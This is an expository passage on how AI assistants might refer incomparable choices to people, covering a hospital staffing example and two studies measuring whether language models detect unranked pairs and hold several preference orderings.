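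The hospital's settings show a problem with the third step. When the weight on helpfulness ranges from 0.30 to 0.45, the two unranked pairs, B against C and A against D, involve the same trade-off. Any change to the range that settles the first pair therefore also settles the second. Putting B above C, for example, also puts A above D, even though the staff may never have discussed that pair or the system may have already flagged it as a hard choice. The staff should at least see which other comparisons their commitment would settle.

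The staff time needed depends on how many choices are hard. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 choices a day, each between two of the five settings, and every pair is equally common. Under the Pareto rule, it would refer 900 of them to the staff. With the weight range, it would refer 200, which at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours of staff time. A commitment to B over C would then end the referrals until new settings appeared. That commitment would save a great deal of work, but it would also mean that a decision made in one meeting settles many later cases.

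Chang accepts that the design would be too slow for some uses and could never be fully autonomous. The draft treats this as a reason to keep AI from deciding alone in fields with many hard choices, such as sentencing and foster care. That argument is persuasive when a committee can take a week to decide, but it is less helpful when a patient needs an answer the same night.

The default applies while people deliberate. If the assistant refers patients to a nurse in the meantime, the safety officer gets the more cautious outcome without persuading anyone, and if it keeps answering them, the representative gets the outcome they prefer. Whoever the default favors may have a reason to prolong the discussion, as under any rule that keeps the current setting until another is clearly better. In hiring, a long delay saves the firm a salary but hurts both candidates.

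A deadline followed by a lottery would reduce the incentive to stall. Chang objects to making foster care decisions by coin toss but accepts that an outside reason, such as the need for haste, can justify it. The hospital would have to decide in advance which cases are urgent enough to justify a lottery.

### Whether language models notice a gap

A system that refers hard choices to people must be able to recognise them. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tested four models on this. In one task, each model received a list of comparisons between 100 items and had to say whether one item was preferred to another. The answer follows by transitivity if a chain of comparisons connects the two items, and otherwise the pair is unranked. Some questions were open-ended, and others were multiple choice with "not enough information" as an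 option. The table gives the share of correct answers when the list had 150 comparisons and the ranked pairs required long chains.

| Model | Unranked, open | Unranked, multiple choice | Ranked, open | Ranked, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

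The perfect scores for unranked pairs are weak evidence of ability, because a model that always answered "not enough information" would also achieve them while getting every ranked pair wrong. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B came close to always giving that answer because they often stopped before finding the chain. On open questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite error and often favoured the item that had won more of its listed comparisons, but it became overcautious when given the extra option. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the multiple-choice format, reliably distinguished ranked from unranked pairs.

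Another task asked models to compare sets of items, based on one person's ranking of 50 items. Suppose one set contains the person's first and fourth choices, and another contains the second and third. The ranking alone does not show which set the person would prefer. In cases like this, at most 20% of the models' answers noted this. At least 80% favoured the set with the highest-ranked item, which amounts to giving that item strict priority. The models did this even when the other set contained 20 items, and their answers seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

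Telling the models not to make assumptions did not reliably correct the error. When they could write and run code, they built the same assumption into their programs. Hosseini and colleagues also cite research in which models failed to show the indecision that people express about hard moral choices. Developers have released newer models since these tests, so the percentages may be out of date. The comparison of question formats still shows that a developer who adds an "I can't rank these" option should also test it on ranked pairs.

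### Several orderings in one model

Language models may also have no single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose repeatedly between pairs of items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which US city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers varied the wording and the order in which they presented each pair.

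If a model's choices come from one ranking plus random noise, then when it picks x over y and y over z at least half the time, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly all the models' choices departed from this pattern by more than noise could explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

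Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. Each time the model chooses, ordering k applies with probability πₖ. The overall chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y))].

Here θₖ(x) is the score of x in ordering k, σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model, and αₖ is the probability that a fair coin is tossed. The next table shows the effective number of orderings, which is 1 when one ordering has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out.

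| Who chose | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| People | 2.6 | – |

In most cases the mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives. The highest counts of orderings may be less reliable, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four orderings well but became less accurate with five. Chawla and colleagues add that they cannot fully distinguish several orderings from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

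In the human data, an ordering that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the choices, and another that protects doctors and executives over both of those groups accounted for 26%. A single ranking can hide this disagreement. Gemma 4 31B matched only the more common ordering. A developer who treated the orderings as separate criteria could leave a pair unranked when they disagreed about it, and refer it to people.

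The study cannot show whether any model already has such gaps, because the models had to choose every time. The coin-toss term would not distinguish a model that could not compare two people from one that considered them equal.

When a model produces several orderings, they do not always reflect different values. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings ranked Denver as the third-largest city on the list, while its main ordering ranked Denver 41st. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities. Leaving Denver unranked would avoid a false answer, but population figures would settle the question.
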